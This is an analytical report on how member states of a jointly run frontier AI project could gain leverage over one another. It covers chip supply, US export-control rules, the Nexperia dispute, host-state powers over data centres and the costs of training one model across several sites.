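# Potential chokepoints inside a jointly run frontier AI project

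## What a joint project is and what gives one member leverage over the others

A joint frontier AI project is one that several governments fund and oversee together to build an AI system at or near the limit of current technology. The states that share in its funding and decisions are its members, and a member with one of the project's facilities on its territory is that facility's host state. Researchers have published designs for such projects since at least 2023, but no group of governments is running one. The closest attempt, a laboratory that seven European states launched on 2 December 2026, has narrower aims and still lacks its legal structure. Claims about how members would treat one another therefore rest on the designs and on the history of other systems that states share.

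States would join because few could afford the work alone. Joining also makes them depend on one another, usually unequally.

### From chips to an answer

Today's AI models consist mainly of model weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers. Computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, when a computer runs a user's question through the weights to produce an answer. Both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, with or without the legal owner's permission. Custody of the weights (physical or cryptographic possession) is therefore separate from ownership.

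*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training is one large fixed cost however many people use the result, while inference costs rise with the number of users and can spread across countries. It projects that the leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, but cautions that the method behind such figures is weak. The fixed cost of training is the main economic reason to pool resources. It also pushes a joint project towards a few big sites, and so towards dependence on whoever hosts them.

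Building a model starts with chips. One company designs them and another manufactures them, relying on lithography machines to print the circuits. Each of those firms answers to a government that can refuse an export licence. The chips then go into a data centre, where the host state has authority over the land, the power supply and who enters. If someone has installed an off switch, it can also be used to halt the machines remotely. Researchers design and supervise the training run on site, and the host state decides which of them to admit through its visa and clearance processes. Training produces a file of weights, and a member with custody of it can copy it or refuse to pass it on.

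For inference, operators load copies of the weights into data centres, which may not be the ones that did the training. A user's question travels over a network to one of these data centres, which computes an answer and sends it back. The operator, or a government that can give the operator orders, can close the user's account, slow the service, supply a weaker version of the model, or read what the user asked.

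These interventions work at different speeds. If a supplier refuses to sell new chips, the old ones keep running and the loss builds up over months or years. If an operator closes accounts, work stops within the hour, though users with access to another model may be working again by the afternoon. A chokepoint is any point that the other members must pass through and that one member can close, slow or put conditions on.

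### How hubs form and how states use them

The political scientists Farrell and Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why such points exist in a world economy that many people expected to become flat and decentralised. They treat the economy as a network of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, in which a few nodes have far more ties than the rest. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. A service becomes more useful as more people use it, and organisations at central nodes learn more than others do, which gives everyone else a reason to stay close to them. An established hub is hard to replace because a challenger must persuade many users to move at the same time. Companies build hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them to gain leverage over others.

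Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks instruct one another to move money. In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York was promoting its own messaging system. European banks and the bank's American rivals feared depending on it, so they built SWIFT together as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels to keep out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its allies could oblige it to hand over information or to cut off a country's banks. The founders had chosen shared ownership and a neutral site to avoid depending on a single supplier, but SWIFT became a hub anyway. Designers of a joint AI project have reason to study the case because they tend to choose the same two remedies.

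Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. It can limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information from what flows through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe many.

A state can do these things only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and the domestic laws and agencies it needs to give the hub's operator orders. Because of the second requirement, a powerful state may hold one kind of power and lack the other. In banking, the United States and its allies could both watch other states and cut them off, so long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could watch without anyone's consent because so much traffic passed through American companies and cables, but it lacked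 the domestic laws and agencies to demand that other states be shut out. European privacy law makes it harder for European governments to exploit data passing through their own territory.

Other scholars doubt that the imbalance lasts. In their work on interdependence, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that networks have several possible hubs, that dependence usually runs in both directions, and that gaps between states narrow with time. Farrell and Newman reply that the networks they studied became more unequal as they grew. They concede that their argument largely doesn't apply to goods with many suppliers. Neither of their two case histories involves AI, and they call the pair a plausibility probe, which is weaker than a test.

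The theory only partly fits a joint project. The chip industry grew through markets, as the theory describes. But the project's data centres, store of weights and service to users would be hubs planned by a handful of governments, which could also plan a second of each. Some of the dependence would be of a simpler, familiar kind, in which a state relies on one supplier and has no substitute.

### Four designs and one laboratory

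The most specific terms are in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes according to their investment. Nine founders would set up an "Intelsat for AGI": the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the votes and host half the compute. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any model above a set threshold of computation, and each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights.

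Forethought suggests that, before the project even exists, founding countries with essential chip industries could bring the US into negotiations by threatening to withhold chips or lithography machines, or to bar their citizens from working on American projects. The author describes the piece as work in progress and notes in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that doubts about the whole idea have grown since the first draft.

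Abecassis and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, propose a partnership that excludes both the US and China. Its members would be what they call bridge powers, countries with considerable talent and computing resources but too little of either to keep up alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and would share costs and benefits through funding, contributions in kind and licences. The founders would decide whether members receive the models under licence or use them through a central service, which would largely determine who depends on whom.

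By their own figures, the US had compute equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They argue that pooling, clever research bets and shared talent can make up for much of the gap. But they acknowledge in their notes that the plan assumes continued access to hardware sold mostly by American companies. The US could therefore control one of the partnership's chokepoints without being a member.

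In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most centralised of the designs. It would have one highly secure facility in a neutral location, with advanced AI development banned everywhere else. They would enforce the ban through compute, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. They set aside whether states would ever agree to this. They also mention a looser alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which they expect would be harder to secure.

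In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. This is a joint project only in a loose sense, because governments might own much of a company or very little. Shares could carry different numbers of votes; in his illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a top-class share has 1,000. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, but would keep the power to block a product or halt development on safety grounds. Bostrom thinks familiar property law would protect investors better than an untried treaty body. He also expects the host government to be strongly tempted to break its promise, and proposes spreading data centres across several countries as one defence.

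Governments have actually set up something smaller. The Élysée, the French president's office, announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) as a public-private venture for sovereign European research in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland are preparing a public consortium that will own a non-profit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, part of it in computing time and engineering help. The seven states are studying whether to contribute 100 million graphics-processor hours a year.

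That allocation equals roughly 11,400 processors running continuously, less than half the number Abecassis and colleagues list for Jupiter, a single German supercomputer. The laboratory plans to work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science. It is hard to call this a frontier project yet, but it has one or two potential chokepoints. AMD, an American chipmaker, is a founding partner, and the launch document leaves open which states will supply the processor hours and from which sites.

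Two other agreements from the autumn of 2026 do not provide for joint development by governments. The physics laboratory CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent on models for particle physics, with no budget or timetable, according to *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). In November the US and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers supply chains and sets up working groups on subjects such as security and AI adoption, according to A News's *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration warns of "undue economic leverage over the participants", as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). This refers to leverage held by hostile outsiders, but the participants also have some over each other.

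### Votes and physical control

Under Forethought's numbers, the US would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%, while the remaining 23% would be offered to further investors. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights or how to amend the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. The US could block any of these, because everyone else combined would have only 48%.

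It would need another 14.7 points to pass one. The eight other founders together have 15, so even a unanimous vote of the founders would only just be enough without outside votes. The main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), which gives any four of them a veto. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement.

The omission could matter because companies may buy some of the 23%, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the US's 52% would amount to 67.5% of those votes. That is just over two-thirds, so the US could decide everything alone under the draft treaty. Forethought also states that the US gets 52% of the votes, so it may intend a different way of counting. A real treaty would have to specify how votes are counted.

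If the host state cuts the power to a data centre, the other members cannot restore it by voting. Forethought's proposal therefore splits the weights and would give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches, in case the US takes over the data centres once the project has succeeded. A member can also have far more control than its share of the votes. The eight smaller founders would average less than 2% of the votes each, yet each would hold a piece of the weights. In Bostrom's design, a government with no shares could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on its own soil.

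Physical control includes three separate powers. The first is the power to stop the other members, which is the chokepoint effect. The second is the power to watch them, by reading the questions their ministries put to the model or by seeing which experiments their researchers run, which is the panopticon effect. The third is the power to continue alone, which requires a full copy of the weights, enough compute on the member's own territory and enough of the staff. Farrell and Newman do not treat this third power separately, but in a joint project it largely decides whether a threat to halt the project is believable. A member that carries out the threat gives up much less if it can continue without its partners than if its own work stops too.

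The designs distribute these powers very differently. MAGIC puts the compute, the weights and the staff in one place, so whoever seized the facility would come close to controlling all three, and the design depends heavily on the site being neutral. The US is the country best placed to stop the bridge powers' partnership by refusing it chips, and would lose little by doing so, since it would carry on with its own models. Under Forethought's plan, the US could shut off half the compute by closing the data centres on its territory, but it could not easily run the jointly built model alone without the other founders' pieces of the weights.

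Watching is the hardest of the three powers to detect. It interrupts nothing, and the members being watched may never find out. It also strengthens the other two powers, because a government that knows what its partners use the model for can tell which interruption would hurt them most.

### A rough measure of leverage

A simple formula helps to compare one chokepoint with another. It is illustrative only, and nobody has fitted it to data:

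**Leverage = (the victim's loss per month × the months it needs to find a substitute) − the holder's own cost**

Suppose a host state closes a site holding half the project's compute (the numbers here are invented). The other members lose €150 million a month in delayed research and interrupted services, and they need 20 months to equip a replacement. The host state permanently loses €800 million, because it forfeits its stake and is left with an idle site. Its leverage is 150 × 20 − 800, or €2,200 million.

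If the members had kept a half-equipped standby site in another country that they could bring into use in four months, the other members' loss would fall to €600 million and the leverage to minus €200 million, meaning that the host state would lose more than they would. If there were no standby site but the host state could use the closed facility to continue alone, its own cost would fall to €200 million. The leverage would then rise to €2,800 million, although the other members would be no worse off than in the original case.

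A member can still be at risk when the result is negative. A government that cares more about security than money may go ahead at a loss. The monthly loss is also constant in the example but unlikely to be in practice. Six months without compute might be an annoyance early in a project but ruinous near a breakthrough, and Forethought expects states to behave quite differently once they believe AGI is near. The formula also leaves out watching, which causes the victim no loss that it can see at the time.

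## Chip supply

No country can make a frontier AI chip alone. An American firm designs it, a Taiwanese firm manufactures it on Dutch machines, and South Korean memory goes into the same package. A joint project would have to keep buying such chips to stay at the frontier, so every state along the chain would have repeated chances to refuse to supply its part.

### From design to minerals

The shares in this table are rounded industry estimates for 2025. The times are rough, and rest on how long comparable efforts have taken.

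| Step | Main suppliers | State with jurisdiction | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, about 75–90% of AI chip sales by value | United States | Months to switch to another American designer; 3 years or more for a newcomer |
| Lithography | ASML, 100% of the machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands | More than 10 years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking and about 90% at the most advanced level | Taiwan | 4–5 years for a new plant |
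| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over half; Samsung and Micron, most of the rest | South Korea; United States for Micron | 1–2 years to move orders between them |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most of it | Taiwan | 1–3 years |
| Critical minerals | Chinese producers, nearly all new gallium and about 90% of refined rare earths | China | 2–5 years |

A buyer unhappy with Nvidia can switch to AMD or rent Google's chips, but will have to rewrite some software. Switching does little to protect a project member from American pressure, because the US government licenses all three companies' chips.

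ASML's position is the hardest to challenge. Its extreme ultraviolet machines needed about two decades of research before chipmakers used them in volume production in 2019. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, so Germany and the US could each delay production in the Netherlands. Plants that already own the machines still need ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep them running.

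Chip fabrication is slow to duplicate, and money only partly solves the problem. A wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, goes through a thousand or more steps over several months. If each of 1,000 steps worked 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips would survive them all; at 99.99%, 90% would. Engineers improve the success rate by running wafers, finding faults and adjusting the equipment, and a new plant cannot buy this experience along with the machines. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It had already mastered the process in Taiwan, and a newcomer would take longer.

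TSMC has sent chips from Arizona back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. That memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, needed more than a year to get one generation of HBM through Nvidia's tests.

China's control of minerals is probably the easiest chokepoint to manage, though it looks alarming in the table. Gallium is used mainly in power electronics and optical links, the quantities are small, and a buyer can store it for years.

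### How US law reaches chips made abroad

The US can regulate a chip that never enters the country. Under its foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad comes under American export law when American technology played a defined part in making it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has issued several versions, which BIS's *Foreign direct product rules analysis table* compares by input, plant, product and destination. Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan for a project data centre in Germany. An export lawyer would ask:

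1. Did American technology or software directly produce the chip, or did it come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology? Every advanced plant uses American machines for steps such as etching and inspection, so the answer is yes.
2. Is the chip powerful enough for the controls on advanced computing? A frontier AI chip is.
3. Does the rule cover the destination? The advanced-computing version covers the whole world, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
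4. Does this sale need a licence? For an ordinary German buyer it currently does not.

An item can fall under American law without needing a licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export control rules on foreign made goods to be amended* explains. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The US therefore already claims jurisdiction over chips that its allies buy freely, and could restrict them just by changing the licence requirements. A chip remains under American law even when it is built into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

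The US first used the rule this way against a single company, the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. In February 2022, BIS announced a version for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian forces entered Ukraine (Export Compliance Training Institute, *Understanding the foreign direct product rule*). Later that year, it extended the Huawei method to other Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added more versions, along with controls on HBM. None of these versions targeted a close ally, but the Russian case suggests that the US could quickly extend the method to another country.

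### What allies can buy

Allies can now buy advanced chips fairly freely. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The US never enforced it, and an interim rule formally ended it on 19 November 2026. It would have put France and Germany in the top tier but limited sales to Poland and Luxembourg, although all four are now preparing the European laboratory EFAI together.

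Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the US thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted to forbidden buyers. None of Forethought's nine proposed founders or the seven EFAI states is among the roughly 45 countries.

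A data centre in an allied country may need American permission because of its customers. The rule requires a licence anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the conversion from TechCrunch. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit.

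Sellers have to ask the operator who its customers are and who owns them. If the operator won't answer, the US presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. American authorities can therefore learn a good deal about who uses an ally's data centres, which is another example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. According to National Law Review, an operator also needs a new authorisation if it starts serving restricted customers above the limit after the sale. This requirement is separate from any technical control inside the chip.

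American licensing rules could cause trouble for Forethought's project, which encourages China to join as a non-founding member. If a project data centre in Japan gave a Chinese company a substantial amount of computing power, the data centre would probably need an American licence, regardless of how the members had voted.

A joint project that designed its own chips would still face US export controls. Manufacturers and packagers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the US counts the designer as "approved" or "authorised". According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Taiwan and most allied countries can qualify as authorised, but those in Israel cannot.

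Allies came close to facing much tougher terms. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to every country, as Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, reported. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes how the terms would have risen with size:

- An order of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have got quick approval.
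- Medium-sized buyers would have had to disclose how they used the equipment and admit American inspectors.
- An organisation putting 200,000 or more in one country would have needed security assurances from its government and would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the US.

The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, according to Abecassis and colleagues. With chips of that class, each would have fallen into the US draft's tier that required inspections. An American official called the draft preliminary, and it never took effect, but it shows which conditions the US has considered attaching to chip sales in friendly countries.

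### Why a supply cut works slowly

A member cut off from new chips can keep running its old ones, so it loses ground only as the others install more.

Suppose five members each have 100 units of compute. If one stops receiving chips while the other four double their compute every year, after t years it will have 1/2^t as much compute as each of the others.

| Years after the cut | Cut-off member | Each other member | Relative to another member | Share of the total |
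|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 25% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% | 3.0% |

The cut-off member falls behind mainly because the other members keep growing. A training run that takes another member three months in year three would take the cut-off member two years. Chip failures make little difference. If 5% of the cut-off member's chips failed each year, its share after three years would be 2.6% instead of 3.0%.

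Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the EU has about 5% of the world's AI compute, the US 75% and China 15%. If the EU alone stopped getting chips and everyone else doubled their compute each year, the EU's share would drop to about 0.7% in three years.

In the earlier leverage formula, the victim's monthly loss starts near zero and climbs, so a supply cut gives little leverage over a decision due within weeks but a lot in a contest that lasts years. The victim has time to negotiate, rent compute elsewhere or find better methods, but not to build its own supply, because a new plant takes longer than the three years in the table. A member cut off just before a large delivery would feel the effect much sooner, because it would be left with a building and no chips to put in it.

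Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would put slow pressure on the data centres, because their existing chips would keep working but the next generation would be harder to get.

### Nexperia, a chipmaker pulled in two

A supply cut does harm much faster when customers need chips every day to build other products. Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. Before the dispute, it made most of its wafers in Europe and packaged most of its chips in China, so each government had part of the production line on its territory.

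The dispute over Nexperia became public in October 2025, after the Dutch government intervened in the company, saying that technology, money and production assets might leave the country. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive and placed Wingtech's voting rights under independent management. China responded with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese operations, which disrupted deliveries and threatened car production. By November, China had let supplies resume and the Netherlands had suspended its intervention order, according to Reuters' *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026).

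Nexperia stayed split. In October, its Chinese units had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. Headquarters then stopped sending them wafers. The Chinese side has since been testing and approving domestic wafer suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Wingtech as saying that the Chinese side's employees lost access to their company accounts in March 2026, and that by the end of August it had replacement business software running and data links with major customers.

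Both sides then sued in their home courts. Wingtech filed in Dongguan in May, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.19 billion), and in August the court froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). The managers appointed by the Dutch court proposed a formal split, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech called this expropriation.

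Later in November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Wingtech's sales in the first half of 2026 fell more than 90% from a year earlier, and by mid-November its shares had lost over 70% of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

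Wingtech owned Nexperia but lost control of its European business because the Dutch state had authority over the headquarters. The Dutch-appointed managers then could not control the plants in China. At first neither half could easily operate without the other, which probably helped the governments reach a quick truce. Once the Chinese half began sourcing its own wafers, it had less reason to compromise. Members of a joint project might likewise restrain one another while they depend on each other's parts of the supply chain, but stop as they develop substitutes.

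The comparison is imperfect because Nexperia's chips use old technology and other companies make them too, and because the two states were never partners in a project. Substitutes for frontier processors would take far longer to develop, so mutual dependence should last longer.

### Which supply-chain states become founders

Forethought wants the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the nine founders because their place in the chip industry gives them what it calls "hard power". The Netherlands has ASML, and Germany makes ASML's mirrors. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Japan supplies wafers, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits, and much of the other equipment. The other five founders already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance.

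The supply chain is also part of the offer to the US. Forethought suggests that partners could guarantee the US a certain number of chips and priority when they are scarce, and could persuade ASML and TSMC to expand. Members would have the right to buy frontier chips, and countries that broke the project's rules would lose all AI-related trade, so the project would control a chip chokepoint against outsiders.

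The threats against the US look less credible than the offer. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, the US could withhold the light sources that go into them. If South Korea withheld memory chips, it would lose its best customers. Forethought concedes that many of these demands seem unlikely today, but argues that the threats may not need to be very credible if the US is asked to give up little. Whether these states could together counterbalance a host state is a separate, harder question.

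Taiwan has the most advanced chip plants but is not a founder. Forethought leaves Taiwan out so that China can join more easily, and would let it apply as an ordinary member under the name Chinese Taipei. This is a reasonable diplomatic trade, but it leaves a gap in the design. The plan depends on TSMC expanding and putting the project's orders first, yet the government with authority over TSMC would have no founder's veto and no piece of the encrypted weights. Taiwan could still slow deliveries, and would have less to lose by doing so than a founder. If China joined, Taiwan would also be supplying a project partly owned by a government that claims its territory. Giving Taiwan founder status under another name, or signing a separate supply treaty with it, would fill the gap, but either would make China harder to recruit.

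### Quotas, stockpiles and jointly owned plants

A treaty could promise each member a fixed share of chip output. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already sets a maximum for sales of certain chips to China. A seller's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the US, and it must show that the sales won't take factory capacity away from American customers. Officials can check both conditions against orders and deliveries, so a treaty could use the same method to set a minimum for each member.

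The weakness of a quota is that the state granting it can also take it back. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US issued a worldwide licensing scheme, announced that it would not enforce the scheme, drafted and withdrew another, and then wrote the current rule. A quota would be most useful in an ordinary shortage, when a manufacturer has to choose between customers and its government has no wish to interfere. If the government were determined to punish a partner, the quota would give that partner little more than grounds for a legal complaint.

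A member with a stockpile does not depend on the supplier's continued goodwill, but chips are expensive to hoard. In the five-member example, a member that wanted to keep pace for three years would need another 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. That reserve of 700 units would be seven times what it already runs, and much of it would be out of date by the third year. The member would do better to install extra chips immediately and use them. Stockpiling makes more sense for gallium, other materials and spare machine parts, which are cheaper and age slowly. Forethought mentions a more political kind of stockpile, in which democracies outside the US buy as many chips as they can and say they will use them only in an international project.

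Jointly owned plants would address the underlying shortage of suppliers, but only slowly. TSMC is building one in Dresden, in which Bosch, Infineon and NXP each hold 10%. It will make older types of chip for cars and industry, so it would do little for an AI project. A jointly owned plant for frontier chips would need ASML's machines and servicing, and its American equipment would bring its output under the foreign direct product rule. The host state could also take control of it regardless of who owned the shares, as happened to Wingtech in Nijmegen.

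Several plants in different member states would be safer than one, provided that packaging and memory production were also spread out. Otherwise, chips would still have to be shipped to Taiwan to be finished, as chips made in Arizona were. Each advanced plant costs $20 billion or more. If members began building in 2027, they could expect volume production to start around 2031 or 2032, and they would depend on existing suppliers until then.

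## Where the data centres stand

A member state that agrees to host a joint project's data centre gains leverage over it, because the state's ordinary powers as a government apply to any building on its territory. The host needs no special role in the chip industry. It can use its leverage within a day on a data centre that is already running, whereas a state that supplies chips has leverage over the next one to be built.

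### What a host state can do

The most drastic step is to take over the site, which governments can do without becoming its owner. In September 2022, Germany put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, under the trusteeship of a federal agency. Rosneft kept its shares but could no longer vote them. The Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to intervene in Nexperia. In the US, the president can invoke the Defense Production Act, which Bostrom points out can force companies to disclose what their systems can do and to put government orders first. Under such an order, a data centre could keep running at full power but do the Pentagon's work before the project's.

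A host state could cut a data centre's power quickly and easily disguise the reason. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the largest AI data centre in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new users, such as data centres, when electricity runs short. A host state could use a similar law against a joint project and call it grid management, and the other members would struggle to prove otherwise.

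A host government can also give orders to the company that runs the data centre. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple, in secret, to give it access to users' encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in the UK. A secret order to a data-centre operator could demand copies of files or logs of experiments run by other members' researchers, which would be a clear case of the panopticon effect.

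The host country can get some information about the project through inspections that look routine, because fire officers, tax inspectors and police all have reasons to enter a large industrial site. Without entering, the grid operator can see how much electricity the site draws, and a sustained rise may show that a large training run has begun. The host can also keep foreign engineers away by refusing them visas or clearances, which leaves its own citizens in charge of the machines.

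### When the operator is foreign

A company's home government can give it orders too, including orders about its sites abroad. In 1982 the US tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by forbidding the foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply it. Dresser France, which belonged to a Texan company, had compressors ready to ship. The French government used its requisition powers to make Dresser France deliver them, and the US responded by barring it from receiving American goods and technology. The compressors were shipped anyway, and the US lifted the sanctions that November.

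France controlled the factory, while the US controlled things the factory would need later. A data centre in France run by an American company would be in much the same position. But because cloud companies manage their machines remotely, the American parent could carry out an order from Washington without help from anyone in France.

American law also applies to data stored abroad. Microsoft spent years fighting a US warrant for emails it stored in Dublin, and won on appeal in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

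France has encouraged French-owned companies to run American software in their own data centres. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, does this with Microsoft's software, and S3NS, a subsidiary of Thales, does it with Google's. Because the operators are French, it is harder for the US to demand data from them. But they still rely on American companies for updates, so over time the US could do roughly what it did to Dresser France, which it cut off from American technology in 1982.

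Abecassis and colleagues advise bridge powers to minimise their use of compute that is foreign-owned or located in non-member states. They would accept renting at the start, but warn that a foreign provider could cut off access to a model or tamper with it. They add that better hardware security might one day make foreign compute safer.

### Compute by country

Abecassis and colleagues used a count of compute by country from October 2025, which is now more than a year old. The last column of this table extrapolates from that count over another 14 months. It assumes that every country's compute kept growing about 2.5 times a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for the performance of leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. The unit is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip.

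| | Counted, October 2025 | Share of these three | Extrapolated to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 77.7% | about 3.1 million |
| China | 231,000 | 16.6% | about 670,000 |
| G7 without the US | 79,000 | 5.7% | about 230,000 |

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset, which covers systems up to March 2025, captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although they believe the shares are broadly right. They also warn that a computer's location does not show who uses it, since many customers rent access remotely. Companies owned about 80% of the capacity in the dataset, so most governments would have to rent, buy or build the compute they brought to a joint project.

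These figures make Forethought's plan look demanding, since half of the project's compute would have to be outside the US. Colossus alone had 200,000 chips in March 2025, about two and a half times the counted compute of the other G7 countries combined. If the American half of the project were only as big as Colossus, the other eight founders would together have to build the same amount of compute. The EU's planned "gigafactories" could help, but only two of those eight founders are in the EU.

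Forethought wants half the compute in the US, partly because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there, and partly to make the plan attractive to Washington. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main limit on the growth of AI supercomputers. If past trends continued, the leading one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Few members could supply that at one site, so a project might have to spread out its data centres even if its members trusted one another.

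### Training one model at several sites

Ordinary training is synchronous, meaning that all the chips move in step. If several sites train a model together this way, each one:

1. keeps a complete copy of the model and takes a different batch of text;
2. calculates the gradient, a list with one number for each weight, showing how to change that weight to reduce the model's errors;
3. exchanges gradients with the other sites, so that everyone can apply the same average change;
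4. waits for that average before it starts the next batch.

A model with a trillion weights has a trillion numbers in its gradient. At two bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 1 terabit per second. If the calculations for each step took 10 seconds, the chips would be idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or 62% of the time. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, the transfer would add an average of 0.16 seconds per step, and the chips would be idle less than 2% of the time.

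The real figures depend on the network. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating. But Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that a common method of averaging, which passes data around a ring of machines, moves roughly twice the gradient's size over each participant's link. Distance matters much less than capacity, since a signal crosses the Atlantic in a few hundredths of a second.

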